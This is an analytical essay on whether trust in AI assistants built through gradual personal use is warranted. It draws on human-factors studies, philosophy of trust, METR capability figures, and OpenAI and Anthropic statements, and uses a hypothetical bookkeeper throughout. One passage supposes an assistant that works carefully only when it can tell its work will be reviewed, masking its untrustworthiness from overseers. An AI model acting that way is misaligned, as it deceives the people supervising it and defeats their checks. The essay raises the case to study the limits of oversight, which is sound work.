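# Building human trust in AI systems through gradual personal use

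## The proposal to build trust gradually

Gradual trust-building is a proposal about how people might come to accept advanced artificial intelligence. People would first use modest AI systems one to one, in settings where they can check and correct a system's work. That experience would lead them to trust such systems and later to accept more capable ones. AI companies make a related case for releasing their models in steps. The main question about the proposal is whether the resulting trust would be warranted, meaning caused by the system's actual trustworthiness, or merely felt. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined trust in autopilots and factory controllers for decades, and their work bears on this question.

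A bookkeeper at a small firm might come to rely on a chatbot through a series of small steps, most of which remove a check on its work. She begins by asking it what a tax term means, and looks the answer up afterwards. A few weeks later she has it draft reminders to customers who pay late, and she reads each one before sending it. Then she connects it to the firm's accounting software, where it matches payments to invoices and she approves every change. By the end of the year it works through the month's accounts overnight, and she reads a one-page summary in the morning.

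Many programmers have taken the same path as the imaginary bookkeeper with Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Its original default setting required the user to approve each action. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's own study of its users, describes how experienced users increasingly let the assistant run without manual approval. Anthropic interprets this as a "steady accumulation of trust", though it acknowledges that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to their taste. The same users also interrupt the assistant more often, according to Digital Watch's summary of the study, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Fewer approvals therefore don't necessarily mean less attention, since some people may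 have stopped checking every step and started intervening when something looks wrong.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

The best-known argument for moving in steps comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. To prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, OpenAI proposed in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) to release successively more powerful systems and gain experience of running them. It argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems", adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are fairly low. Because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong, OpenAI preferred to learn from each release and correct course quickly rather than plan without that experience,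 and it wanted to avoid situations that allow only one attempt. It said it would change its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* objected that the argument, as written, does not support research at full speed.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) describes releasing a system to "a steadily broadening group of people", on the ground that laboratory work cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse it.

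Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI turned this into a claim about the safety of the next model. The company says it used to picture AGI as a single discontinuous moment. On that view, it made sense to treat existing systems with outsized caution, and OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. This follows only if the series is continuous in the respects that matter for safety. OpenAI partly concedes the difficulty, writing that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

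Gradual release could let laws, jobs and habits adjust, teach the developer how its systems fail, and build public trust. OpenAI claimed the first two benefits in 2023 and again in 2025, but not the third. Its 2025 statement mentions trust as a benefit of better tools for supervising AI systems. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), restates the strategy, saying that society needs time to contend with "each successive level of AI capability", but he doesn't promise public trust either. OpenAI's August 2026 newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, does connect trust with wider use, but in explaining why the company had slowed some training runs to work on safeguards. It attributes trust to safer models, not to people's longer experience with them.

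The distinction matters in practice because the public can adapt well to AI without trusting it more. A public that has learned to double-check a chatbot's legal citations, for example, has adapted well but trusts the chatbot less than it did.

Some proponents link hands-on use with trust. Wharton Magazine's *Are you ready to embrace AI* reports a talk by Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who traced low trust in AI to worry about losing agency and encouraged people to play around with the technology. Playing around is a good way to learn what a tool can do for you, but it reveals much less about how often the tool fails.

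Anthropic also proposes building trust incrementally, but in its version it is mainly the developer who comes to trust the model. In the document describing the character it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic says humans should keep the power to correct the models for now and give them more freedom step by step as trust grows. It adds that people usually trust a person or system in proportion to their insight into its intentions and abilities, which they gain from direct checks, a track record or both. A developer can run tests and examine how it trained the model, while the bookkeeper has little to go on besides the part of the track record she happened to see.

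### The argument in five claims

The full case for gradual trust needs more steps than any of these statements supplies. It comes to five claims:

1. Repeated use gives a user evidence about a system.
2. The user's trust follows that evidence.
3. Human oversight catches failures while the stakes are low.
4. The trust carries over to more capable successors.
5. Those successors deserve it.

The bookkeeper's evidence is the payments she has seen the assistant match, rightly or wrongly. She gathers it only from tasks she has assigned, and only when she can tell a right answer from a wrong one. If she misses an error, she will remember that night's work as a success. The argument therefore relies on oversight both to stop mistaken payments before the money leaves the account and to produce the corrections that keep her experience from misleading her.

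Even with plenty of evidence to go on, she might instead trust the assistant because it writes pleasantly or because she is tired of checking.

Whether trust should carry over becomes a practical question when the vendor replaces the model but keeps the same name and interface. The user's year of experience was with the old model. If she extends her trust to the new one and it handles unfamiliar tasks badly, gradual use has left her more exposed than a wary newcomer would be. If the new model is excellent and she refuses to use it, she has gained nothing from the early stages.

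OpenAI's 2025 argument includes a reason to think that successors will deserve trust, which is that the developer will have learned from earlier failures. But that reason concerns engineering, and it would be just as strong if users had remained suspicious throughout.

### Trust, reliance, acceptance and trustworthiness

Researchers have used the word "trust" for an expectation, a willingness to take a risk and a kind of behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review of how people depend on automated systems, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a human being or a machine. The bookkeeper trusts her assistant if she expects the overnight run to get the accounts right, when she cannot be sure of it and will have to answer for the mistakes. Trust requires uncertainty, so someone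 who has already done a sum by hand does not need to trust a calculator to get it right.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act, as the bookkeeper does when she files the accounts it prepared. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude, because trust is only one of the things that affect reliance. Others include workload, a person's confidence in their own skill, and the effort it takes to switch the automation on. On deadline day, the bookkeeper may file accounts that she has doubts about. The Claude Code findings call for care for the same reason, since Anthropic infers trust from a record of approvals, which measures reliance.

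Acceptance is willingness to use a system or have it deployed, and it can exist without trust. The bookkeeper might agree that the firm should buy the assistant because its competitors have one, but still recheck every figure.

Trustworthiness is the system's actual ability and disposition to do what people trust it to do. If the assistant matches 98 out of 100 payments correctly, including on nights when nobody checks, that accuracy is part of its trustworthiness regardless of what the bookkeeper thinks of it.

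Lee and See sort the information people can base trust on into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Everyday use mostly supplies information about performance. A chatbot user sees many answers but almost nothing of how the system works or what its designers intended. Research on trust between people, which Lee and See draw on, suggests that trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile.

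They also write that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. The most widely used definition in their review, from the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, goes further, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party. The gradual approach, however, builds trust under supervision, although trust matters most once supervision has become hard. A person who approves every step is not yet very vulnerable to the assistant, so the early stages test her trust only lightly.

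### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley, writing in 1997, supplied the standard names for what goes wrong when people misjudge automation. Misuse is overreliance: people rely on a system that does not merit it, and they monitor it poorly or make biased decisions as a result. Disuse is the neglect or rejection of a system that does merit reliance. (In AI policy "misuse" usually means that someone uses AI to do harm, and OpenAI uses the word that way. The human-factors term implies no bad intent.)

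Lee and See give examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits the equipment could have brought.

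According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers overlook how rarely the event they want to detect happens. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and an alert catches 99% of frauds but wrongly flags 5% of honest payments. In 1,000 payments, it will flag about 50 honest ones and one fraud, so about 98% of its alerts are false. A clerk who starts to ignore the alerts has learned from repeated experience, as the proposal expects, but will probably miss the fraud.

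Lee and See recommend calibration, which means matching a person's trust to what the system can do. Trust above that level leads to misuse, and trust below it leads to disuse. By this standard, more trust is an improvement only where people trust too little, and a programme that raised everybody's trust would reduce disuse but increase misuse. Anthropic's study offers some support for the view that people currently trust too little. The company suggests that the freedom users give its models "lags behind what they can handle", which, if right, is a mild form of disuse. However, trustworthiness depends on more than capability. It also depends on how the model behaves when a task goes badly or when the instructions leave room for harm.

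### Why the question matters in late 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The nonprofit METR tracks this with a 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which a model should succeed half the time. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks, mostly in software, could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal's (2026) news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the best models at about one human working week, with the length doubling every 3.6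 months, although no model met the standard on work that calls for judgment.

These figures raise two problems for the proposal. Anyone can read a chatbot's paragraph in a minute, but properly checking a week's work may take a day, and a system fails about half the tasks at its 50% horizon. Task length that doubles every 3.6 months also grows about tenfold in a year, so users face the successor problem within a year, when much of their experience comes from systems far weaker than the one they now use.

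The gradual path is also getting shorter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on the company's individual and team plans would no longer ask for approval of each action. Instead, an automated check reviews the actions and blocks the risky ones. In October, Anthropic extended the change to most of its Claude apps. It defends the new default with tests in which the automated check stopped more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Many users had already reduced their own oversight. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or told the assistant to stop asking about shell commands. Those users had some experience of the old default before it changed, but newcomers start without the months of approving and correcting in which the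 proposal expects trust to form.

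## Warranted trust and merely felt trust

Two people can feel equally confident in an AI assistant for different reasons. One may have spent a year correcting its work, while the other just likes the way it writes. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) separates such cases by what caused the trust.

### Contracts and causes

Their account begins with a contract, which is a stated expectation about how a system will behave. The bookkeeper might trust her assistant to match payments to the right invoices, keep customers' details private, and send no money without her approval. Each is a separate contract, and she could be right to trust the assistant with the invoices but wrong to trust it with the customers' details.

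A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it, and unwarranted otherwise. Distrust is warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract caused it.

Stating the contract precisely can make even a poor system usable. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that gets only half of its yes-or-no decisions right but does better on some kinds of case than on others. Someone who knows which cases those are can trust the model on them and ignore it on the rest. For example, a bookkeeper who learns that her AI assistant makes mistakes with foreign currencies can still use it for domestic invoices.

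In this definition, trustworthiness has "caused" a person's trust if changing how trustworthy the system is would change how much the person trusts it. Someone might trust an app because it looks good. Well-funded developers tend to produce both better models and better interfaces, so the app's look is a clue to its quality. But if the developer kept the interface and put a worse model behind it, this person would trust the app as much as before. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the current model is excellent.

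One way to test whether a person's trust is warranted is to ask whether it would fall if the system became less trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers measure a user's trust, then weaken the model, improve it or replace it with one that is always right, and measure the trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it is warranted.

Taken literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy, because it only requires that some change in capability would change the trust. Even a devoted user would trust the assistant less if it deleted her accounts. The test is more useful when applied to a particular decline in capability, and the result then depends on how much the person checks. Suppose the share of payments that the assistant matches correctly drops from 98% to 90%. If the bookkeeper checks five random payments each morning, she has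 a 59% chance of seeing no error on the first day. If she checks 20, the chance is 12%.

### Trust that is right by luck

Researchers often use "appropriate", "calibrated", "warranted" and "justified" trust interchangeably. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers and tried to distinguish the terms. They call trust appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. Trust is calibrated when the person reaches that match by correcting too much or too little trust over repeated use. They adopt the causal definition of warranted trust, and they call trust justified when a person's behaviour towards the system suits its trustworthiness.

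Philosophers usually mean something else by "justified". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats justified trust as rational trust, such as trust based on good evidence. Trust can be justified in this sense even when the trusted party is not trustworthy. A convincing forged safety certificate could justify a careful buyer's trust in a dangerous product, but that trust would be neither appropriate nor warranted. According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), it is also reasonable to withhold trust from a system with a poor record or opaque training data. By that standard, a user makes no mistake in reasoning when she turns down an excellent new model because she has seen no evidence about it.

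Appropriate trust can be a matter of luck. Imagine two bookkeepers who rightly believe that their assistant matches 98% of payments correctly. One got the figure from her log of corrections, while the other guessed it because the assistant seemed competent. Both have appropriate trust, but only the first has warranted trust. If an update then cuts the accuracy to 90%, the first will log more corrections and trust the assistant less, while the second will go on believing the 98% figure until a supplier complains.

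*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) leaves even more room for luck. In its model, people decide whether to trust a system by weighing how trustworthy it seems against the risks of the situation, and their trust is appropriate if they make the decision they should have made. Two mistakes can then cancel out. For example, a driver who overrates both her navigation system and her usual route may still pick the better one.

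Warranted trust can also be at the wrong level. A user whose confidence rises and falls with an assistant's accuracy, but always stays ten points above it, passes the causal test but still trusts the assistant too much. Mehrotra and colleagues expect warranted trust to be appropriate in most cases, though not by definition. Gradual trust-building would have to produce both the right level of trust today and some way for that level to change when the system does.

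### Four users

If a user trusts her assistant because she finds it charming, and it happens to be reliable, her trust is appropriate but unwarranted. She would trust the model just as much if it got worse but kept its manner. Jacovi and colleagues point out that unwarranted trust in a trustworthy system will not end in betrayal. But her safety depends entirely on the system staying reliable. They also cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

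Another user has checked the results of 200 sessions with an assistant and found no errors. Her trust is warranted, at least for common errors, because if the model made errors in one session in 50, she would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing 200 sessions without any. The vendor then replaces the model without telling her. The next morning she trusts the new model just as much, but that trust is unwarranted, even if the new model is better, because nothing about the new model has influenced her yet.

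How long her trust stays unwarranted depends on whether she still checks. If the new model fails in one session in 50 and she catches every failure, she will see the first one after 50 sessions on average. If she stopped checking because of the 200 quiet sessions, she may never see one. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who wrote that with every upgrade of his word processor, his trust in many of its functions became "tentative and skeptical". When a model is replaced silently, the user gets no cue to be cautious in this way.

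Someone who never checks anything herself can still pass the test if she relies on sound published audits. If the system gets worse, she will learn of it from the next audit and trust the system less. Jacovi and colleagues count expert opinion and formal testing as legitimate sources of warranted trust, provided that only a system capable of keeping the contract could pass the evaluation. This condition is demanding because the evaluation's cases have to resemble the user's own, the score has to measure what she cares about, and the system and its tasks must not have changed much since. An audit of last year's model would be little help if the vendor has just replaced that model.

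She also has to be able to understand the audit. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that audits should support trust only by revealing who is trustworthy and who isn't, and that many accountability systems give non-experts nothing they can use. Simplified scores are easier to read but often mislead. School league tables, for example, treat exam grades in all subjects as equivalent.

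The fourth user trusts an assistant because of the company's name. O'Neill lists brand names, specifications and guarantees among the indirect clues that an intelligent shopper may use. Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in a developer as trust between people, and say that their definition of "warranted" doesn't apply to it. This user's trust would still fall if the assistant got worse and its failures became public, hurt the company's reputation and came to her attention. That might well happen with a fault that affects millions of customers, but probably not with one that affects only bookkeepers who have foreign suppliers. A brand also covers many products, so a company's good phones may sustain her trust in its bad assistant.

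These cases complicate the proposal to build trust through gradual personal use. The reader of audits has warranted trust without any personal experience, and the trust of the user with 200 sessions stopped being warranted overnight. Personal use can produce warranted trust, but it isn't required, and it works only as long as the user would notice a change.

### Is it enough to see what a system does?

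*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) defends a view that seems more favorable to learning by use. Its full title states that "black-box interaction is necessary and sufficient" for trust. Black-box interaction means running a system on inputs of one's choice without looking inside it.

Shen treats an AI system as a function *f* that turns input into output and always gives the same output for the same input. A contract specifies the data that the system will face, the tasks it should perform, and a rule for counting the result as a success or a failure. To judge whether the system is trustworthy, a person estimates

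P(*f* succeeds on the contract | *B*),

the probability of success given *B*, her evidence about the system's behaviour. Someone who can run *f* at will, on any data, can collect whatever behavioural evidence the estimate requires. Interaction is therefore sufficient for evaluating trust, and understanding the system's inner workings is not necessary. Shen gives the example of heart patients who check their pulse after receiving a pacemaker but gradually come to trust it without knowing how it works.

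Shen argues for the "necessary" half mostly by analogy. Doctors want trials of a drug as well as a theory of why it should work, and programmers test complex code as well as read it. Shen limits this half of the claim to "many real problems", accepting that inspection may be enough for a simple model with a simple contract.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that users need personal experience. Somebody has to run the system, but it doesn't have to be the user. Shen thinks leaving testing to users alone can be unproductive, and wants developers to present evidence to them much as lawyers present evidence to a jury.

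Most users also lack the access that the argument assumes. Shen says a researcher who uses a closed model through a rate-limited web app has only limited ability to run it. The bookkeeper is in much the same position. She can't rerun last night's accounts a thousand times with small changes, and the vendor decides which version of the model she gets. Shen handles randomness by treating the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, as part of the input. The model's version and its memory of past sessions could be treated the same way, but the bookkeeper doesn't control those inputs, so to her the system isn't the fixed function that the argument assumes.

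Rare failures are a serious problem for learning by use. Suppose an assistant does something disastrous in one session out of 1,000. A user who checks every session perfectly still has an 82% chance of getting through 200 sessions without seeing it happen. She would need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which would take more than eight years at one session a day. A laboratory could run 3,000 sessions in an afternoon, so Shen's claim holds for testers with enough computing power and realistic test cases, but not for the individual user. Her 200 sessions can warrant trust that the assistant seldom makes ordinary mistakes, but not that it will never do something disastrous.

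Looking inside a model can sometimes replace many trials. Shen describes an image classifier that had learned to recognise chocolate sauce by the presence of a spoon. Anyone who discovers this knows that the model will fail on sauce without spoons, whereas a tester whose pictures all included spoons might never find out. Shen accepts that this kind of knowledge needs less data and is especially good at exposing weaknesses, but denies that it is strictly necessary.

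A further difficulty is that a system may behave differently when someone is watching. Shen's framework can in principle cover this case, since the system can react to being watched only if something in its input reveals that it is. A tester who could reproduce the unwatched input exactly would see the unwatched behaviour. But the tester would have to know which details matter and remove every sign of the test. O'Neill observes that untrustworthy people have to mask their untrustworthiness, because their claims fail if others can easily see through them. If an AI system masked its untrustworthiness too, its good record would be evidence only of how it behaves when observed.

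The bookkeeper's own routine could signal to the assistant whether its work will be reviewed. For months she approved every change, so the assistant built its record in sessions where its input showed that a human would check the work. She then turned approvals off and relied on that record. If the assistant were careful only while approvals were on, nothing in the supervised months would have lowered her trust. Her trust was warranted for the contract "works well when I approve each step" but not for "works well on its own". The case also fits poorly with Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trustworthiness as the capability to keep a contract. An assistant that works well only under review has that capability but lacks the disposition to use it when nobody is checking.

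### Trust and mere reliance

Lee and See allow for trust in machines, but many philosophers would say that people can only rely on machines. These philosophers use "reliance" more broadly than human-factors researchers do, to mean counting on something whether or not one expects goodwill from it.

The distinction goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which describes trusting someone as depending on their goodwill and so being vulnerable to its limits. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they had relied on his habits and not on his goodwill.

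If Baier is right, and if AI systems have no goodwill, gradual use cannot produce trust in a system. It can produce well-founded reliance, which may be all the bookkeeper needs from software that matches payments. Any trust in the full sense would be in the people behind the software, and she learns little about their goodwill from months of correct invoices.

Baier also offers a moral test that the causal test doesn't replace. A trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that one side relies on qualities in the other, such as gullibility, that would weaken if the other side knew about that reliance. Suppose a vendor counts on users' fondness for an assistant to make them forgive its errors. If users would be less forgiving once they learned this, the relationship fails Baier's test, even if the assistant is accurate.

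Writers on AI have drawn opposite conclusions from Baier's distinction. Jacovi and colleagues note that people attribute intentions to AI systems, and conclude that "reliance" is the wrong word for the relationship. Shen considers AI a tool without moral agency, leaves goodwill and integrity out of the account of trust, and urges developers to discourage people from treating AI as human. Both descriptions could be accurate, since users may well feel betrayed by a system that never had any goodwill toward them.

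The political scientist Russell Hardin bases trust on self-interest instead of goodwill. In a passage reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he says that I trust you because you want our relationship to continue and so have your own reasons to consider my interests, which he calls encapsulated interest. Software presumably doesn't value a relationship, but the company that sells it values the subscription, so for Hardin the proposal would be about the vendor's incentives. Regular use gives the vendor a reason to treat the bookkeeper well as long as she can leave. Once the product holds a year of her accounts and leaving is hard, that reason is weaker, although her trust may be at its highest.

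The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Hardin's account with the case of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him well, but only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves the interests they can see and ignores their interest in not being objectified, so he is reliable but not trustworthy. A vendor might similarly look after what a customer notices, such as speed and politeness, and neglect what she can't see, such as the use of her data, and she would not learn of the neglect from her own experience.

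In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill recommends trusting the trustworthy and refusing to trust the rest. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she says. For the proposal to succeed by that standard, six months of use would have to make people better at telling which systems are reliable, and for which tasks. O'Neill doubts that experience alone can do this. Repeated dealings work well enough for judging a newsagent, she argues, but in complex societies people depend on strangers, opaque institutions and specialist knowledge, which they have to judge by indirect evidence. If she is right, the proposal needs published tests as well as personal use from the start.

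Other philosophers think people can trust objects in a way that goes beyond relying on them. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues against the usual view that people really do trust a ladder to hold their weight. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes one kind of trust as relying on something while putting its reliability out of mind. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold. If it fails, she may feel betrayed, much as people feel betrayed by their own memory or shaking hands, because she had made the rope part of how she acts. Nguyen argues that she trusts the rope itself rather than its manufacturer, since climbers considering an old rope want to know what that particular rope has been through.

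Nguyen's account fits the bookkeeper's year well. While she approves every change, she relies on the assistant but doesn't yet trust it. She begins to trust it when she stops asking whether the accounts are right. The account also suggests why it is hard to keep such trust warranted. Nguyen argues that people with limited time and attention have to stop questioning many things, and in an essay for the New Statesman (2021) he calls the resulting openness "enormously efficient – and dangerous". Someone who has stopped questioning a system will find it hard to notice when it gets worse. The bookkeeper's trust can stay warranted only if something, such as an alarm, an audit or a colleague's complaint, would make her start asking again.

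## How repeated experience changes trust

The proposal's first two claims are that using a system gives people evidence about it and that their trust follows this evidence. Psychologists can test both by having people work with an automated system that sometimes fails and repeatedly asking how much they trust it. Ratings generally rise after successes and fall after failures. How quickly the ratings adjust and where they settle also matter for the proposal, because a user can react to every success and failure and still trust a system far too much or too little.

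### What people learn from use

Using a system can teach people about its performance, process and purpose, the three bases of trust that Lee and See distinguish. The bookkeeper learns about performance whenever her assistant matches a payment. If she notices that it checks the amount before the customer's name, she learns about its process and can predict that it will confuse two customers who owe the same sum. If she reads that the vendor built it for firms that trade in one currency, she learns about its purpose.

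Trust doesn't always develop in the same order. In Zuboff's study of workers adapting to new technology, trust rested first on trial and error, then on understanding, and finally on faith. In contrast, Muir and Moray found that operators who started with a written description of the automation's purpose began with faith and only later judged how predictable the system was. Lee and See conclude that the way trust develops depends on the information available and doesn't follow fixed stages. People who buy an AI product have usually seen its advertising first, so their early use tests trust they already have.

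*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) draws on a model by Hoff and Bashir that divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust comes from a person's lasting characteristics, such as age. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as how well she knows the subject. Learned trust comes from experience. Its initial part includes the expectations she brings to the system, and its dynamic part changes as she uses the system. The proposal relies mainly on the dynamic part.

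Experience with a system seems able to affect trust more than a person's temperament does. Tolmeijer and colleagues had 201 people search for housing in three sessions over a week, with optional advice from a computer system. Of the personal characteristics they measured, only age and affinity with technology significantly affected trust, and both effects were small. A person's general propensity to trust other people made no significant difference.

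### Lee and Moray's simulated plant

Lee and Moray were the first to treat trust in automation as a time series, a quantity they could measure repeatedly and predict from its earlier values. In experiments that Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could control a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and the plant sometimes developed faults.

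Lee and Moray's model calculates trust at each moment from trust at the previous moment, how well the task is going, and whether a fault has occurred. The effect of a fault follows a first-order equation, which in its simplest form is

new trust = old trust + *k* × (target − old trust),

where the target is the level that current conditions would eventually produce and *k* is a fixed fraction. Suppose *k* is 0.2 and a fault lowers the target from 0.8 to 0.4. Trust then falls to 0.72, 0.66 and 0.60 over the next three steps. The largest change comes immediately, and the rest of the effect spreads over time. Lee and See call this inertia. The time-series analysis accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how operators relied on the automation.

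Trust also depended on the type of fault. Trust fell after a temporary fault and then recovered. A permanent fault lowered trust until the operators understood it and learned to work around it. One controller's failure did not lower trust in similar but independent controllers. In related experiments by Muir and Moray, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error. The operators were learning when the automation would fail as well as how often.

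Trust did not recover fully when the automation improved. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic controller worked. A user who stops using a system loses her main source of evidence about it.

### Guo and Yang's model

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) builds a model on three earlier findings: present trust depends on previous trust, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as a person gains experience with the same system. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also cites several studies in which failures had the larger effect, but notes that these studies included only a few failures.

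In the model, a person's trust after task *i* is a number between 0 and 1 drawn from a beta distribution, a probability curve whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Its mean, which serves as the prediction, is

predicted trust = α / (α + β).

One can think of α as the person's accumulated good experience and β as her accumulated bad experience. Each success adds a fixed weight, w_s, to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight, w_f, to β. Four numbers therefore describe a person: the two weights and her starting values of α and β, which reflect her attitude before the first task.

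Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Each participant steered four drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats, and could see only one of the two tasks at a time. An automatic detector helped with the images and was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after each one.

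To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang first estimated likely values for the four numbers from the other 38 people's data. They then adjusted the estimates using the person's own ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that. Their model's typical error (the root mean square error) was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo. When Guo and Yang's model was given a new rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085. Part of its accuracy therefore comes from regular correction, so the test is much stronger evidence for its predictions over the next few trials than over the next year.

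Most participants gave failures more weight than successes. Guo and Yang also sorted people into three types: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed roughly as the model predicts; "oscillators", whose trust swung widely; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost throughout, although the detector was right at least 70% of the time. Experience apparently did little to change their minds, at least within an hour.

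### A worked example

Guo and Yang illustrate the model with a success weight of 20 and a failure weight of 50. If a user with those weights starts with α and β both at 50, her initial trust is 0.50.

| What the user has seen | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 10 successes | 250 | 50 | 0.83 |
| 10 successes, then 1 failure | 250 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 100 successes | 2,050 | 50 | 0.98 |
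| 100 successes, then 1 failure | 2,050 | 100 | 0.95 |

The same failure lowers her trust by 12 points after ten successes but by only about 2 points after 100. This is because a failure reduces trust by the fraction w_f / (α + β + w_f), and α + β grows with every task. One failure would reduce her trust by a third at the start, but by only about one-fortieth after 100 successes. In the simple version of Lee and Moray's equation, this fraction never changes, and Guo and Yang think the difference helps explain why their model predicts better.

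Some experiments with robots fit the idea that early failures damage trust the most. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites work by Nesset and colleagues in which the first failure reduced trust more than later ones did. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a robot that bathed people fell when the robot first made errors, then returned almost to its original level even though the errors continued. *Oops, I Did It Again* also describes a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions while its error rate stayed constant.

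When users' trust rises in a system that hasn't improved, they may have started out too wary and be approaching the right level, or they may just be getting used to mistakes. Guo and Yang's model can produce the first pattern without any change in how a person weighs failures. If a person's trust starts below the level where it will settle, a steady mix of successes and failures will raise it.

### Where trust settles

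Over many tasks with a system of constant reliability *r*, the starting values stop mattering and trust approaches

*r* · w_s / (*r* · w_s + (1 − *r*) · w_f).

If a person gives successes and failures equal weight, this equals *r*, and her trust eventually matches the system's reliability. With weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, her trust settles below the system's reliability, at 0.78 for a system that is 90% reliable, 0.62 for one that is 80% reliable, and 0.48 for one that is 70% reliable. More practice with the same system will not close the gap, because each failure still counts as much as two and a half successes.

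This user's trust meets the causal test for warranted trust, since she would eventually trust a better system more, but it settles below the system's reliability. That gap isn't necessarily a mistake. Guo and Yang's participants rated the drones' reliability separately from their trust in them, and someone might accurately rate a system as 90% reliable but report less trust because its failures have serious consequences. But if she turns down useful help as a result, her low trust leads to disuse.

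*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people who could see how an AI system's predictions turned out generally trusted it more over time, because it was accurate. But when they trusted it on a task where it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust and performance both fell on the next task. The system was still better than people on average, so they lost some of the benefit by trusting it less after one bad result.

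The long-run formula assumes that the user sees every failure. If she misses some and counts them as successes, her trust settles higher. With the weights above and a 90% reliable system, her trust would settle at 0.90 if she noticed about 43% of the failures, but at 0.95, which is too high, if she noticed only 20%. So the same person can trust a system too little when its errors are obvious and too much when they are hard to spot. For example, a wrong total in the bookkeeper's accounts may be noticed the same day, while an expense in the wrong tax category may go unnoticed until an audit.

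### Trust can lag behind a decline

A long record of good performance also makes trust slower to fall when a system gets worse. Suppose the same user has seen 90 successes and 10 failures, which puts her trust at 0.77, slightly too low for the system's reliability. That reliability then drops to 50%. After ten more tasks, five of them failures, her trust is still 0.71, which is much too high. Her trust would take about 87 tasks at the new reliability to fall to 0.50, and it would eventually approach 0.29.

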